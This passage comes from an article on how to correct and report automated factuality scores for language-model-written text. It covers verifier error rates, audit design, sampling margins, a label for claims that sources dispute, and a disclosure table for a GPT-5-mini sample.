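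Even when t is measured on the right claims, small errors in it matter if t and f are close. If model A's t were really 55% instead of 50%, its corrected score would be 82% instead of 90%. Measuring a t of about 50% to within five points takes nearly 400 claims known to be true.

A high agreement rate between scorer and humans can't replace t and f, the shares of true and false claims that the scorer accepts. Suppose 80% of claims are true. A scorer with a t of 80% and an f of zero agrees with the truth on 84% of claims and gives a score of 64%. A scorer with a t of 90% and an f of 40% also agrees on 84%, but it gives a score of 80%, which happens to be correct.

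The human labels also have to record whether the claims are true. Many audits only check whether the verifier read its evidence correctly. Saeed and Razniewski's annotator, for example, compared verdicts with the Wikipedia text. In the Wardere biography, such an annotator would confirm that her page doesn't mention the honour and would agree with all eight verdicts. A correction based on that audit would leave the score at 75%, although 87.5% of the claims are true. To measure t, annotators have to check sources beyond the one the scorer used.

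A more direct method is to check samples of accepted and rejected claims separately:

p = M × (share of accepted claims that are true) + (1 − M) × (share of rejected claims that are true)

With 100 claims of each kind, and assuming claims are independent, the estimate for model B has a margin of about ±2 points, which a plain random sample would need roughly 1,500 claims to match. For model A, the margin is about ±4 points, no better than checking 200 of its claims at random and ignoring the scorer. The correction therefore saves the most checking where the scorer was already good, and almost none on subjects the source covers poorly.

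### Showing that sources disagree

Sources sometimes conflict, as they did in April 2020 on whether COVID-19 was airborne, and checking more claims doesn't settle such questions. A scorer could add a fourth label for these claims and show the passages on each side with their dates. FactBench's "undecidable" label covers such conflicts, but it also covers vague claims and claims that the search results don't mention.

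A fourth label is hard to test because few datasets contain enough examples. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) uses 293 claims with four labels, including "conflicting". Of these, 100 come from AVeriTeC, a collection of real-world claims. In that group, 66 claims are refuted, so a program that always answered "refuted" would be 66% accurate. The two smallest classes have seven and six claims. If "conflicting" is one of them, a single mistake changes the accuracy on it by about 15 percentage points.

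The label would also make scores sensitive to bad pages. Suppose a scorer reads ten results, and each has a 2% chance of wrongly contradicting a true claim. About 18% of true claims would then appear disputed (1 − 0.98¹⁰). Weighting sources by reliability would reduce this, but somebody would have to choose the weights, and critics will dispute them as they dispute Wikipedia's rules. Showing the passages at least lets a reader see whether a dispute is between historians, as with the Haymarket trial, or between a university and a crank.

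### What to publish with a score

Even after these repairs, a percentage isn't safe to quote on its own. A developer who publishes a score should also state what the answers were checked against, when they were checked, and how claims were handled if they could be neither confirmed nor refuted from the source. Most of this information is available for GPT-5-mini's random sample in LLMpedia.

| What to state | Random sample of GPT-5-mini's articles |
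|---|---|
| Reference source | Each subject's full English Wikipedia page |
| Date | Articles written between January and March 2026 |
| Answers left out | 433 of 1,000 subjects, which have no Wikipedia page |
| Label rule | Three labels, with "refuted" only for a claim that the page contradicts |
| Result | 68.4% supported, 1.2% refuted, 30.5% undecided |
| Audit | One annotator compared 99 verdicts with the Wikipedia text |

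The date should also cover the Wikipedia pages, since an edit can change a verdict. The audit is the weakest entry because it doesn't estimate how many undecided claims are true. Checking 200 of them against sources beyond Wikipedia would take about 80 hours at the pace of Huang and colleagues' experts. If people could settle all 200, the uncertainty about the model's accuracy would shrink from a 30-point range to roughly two points either way.
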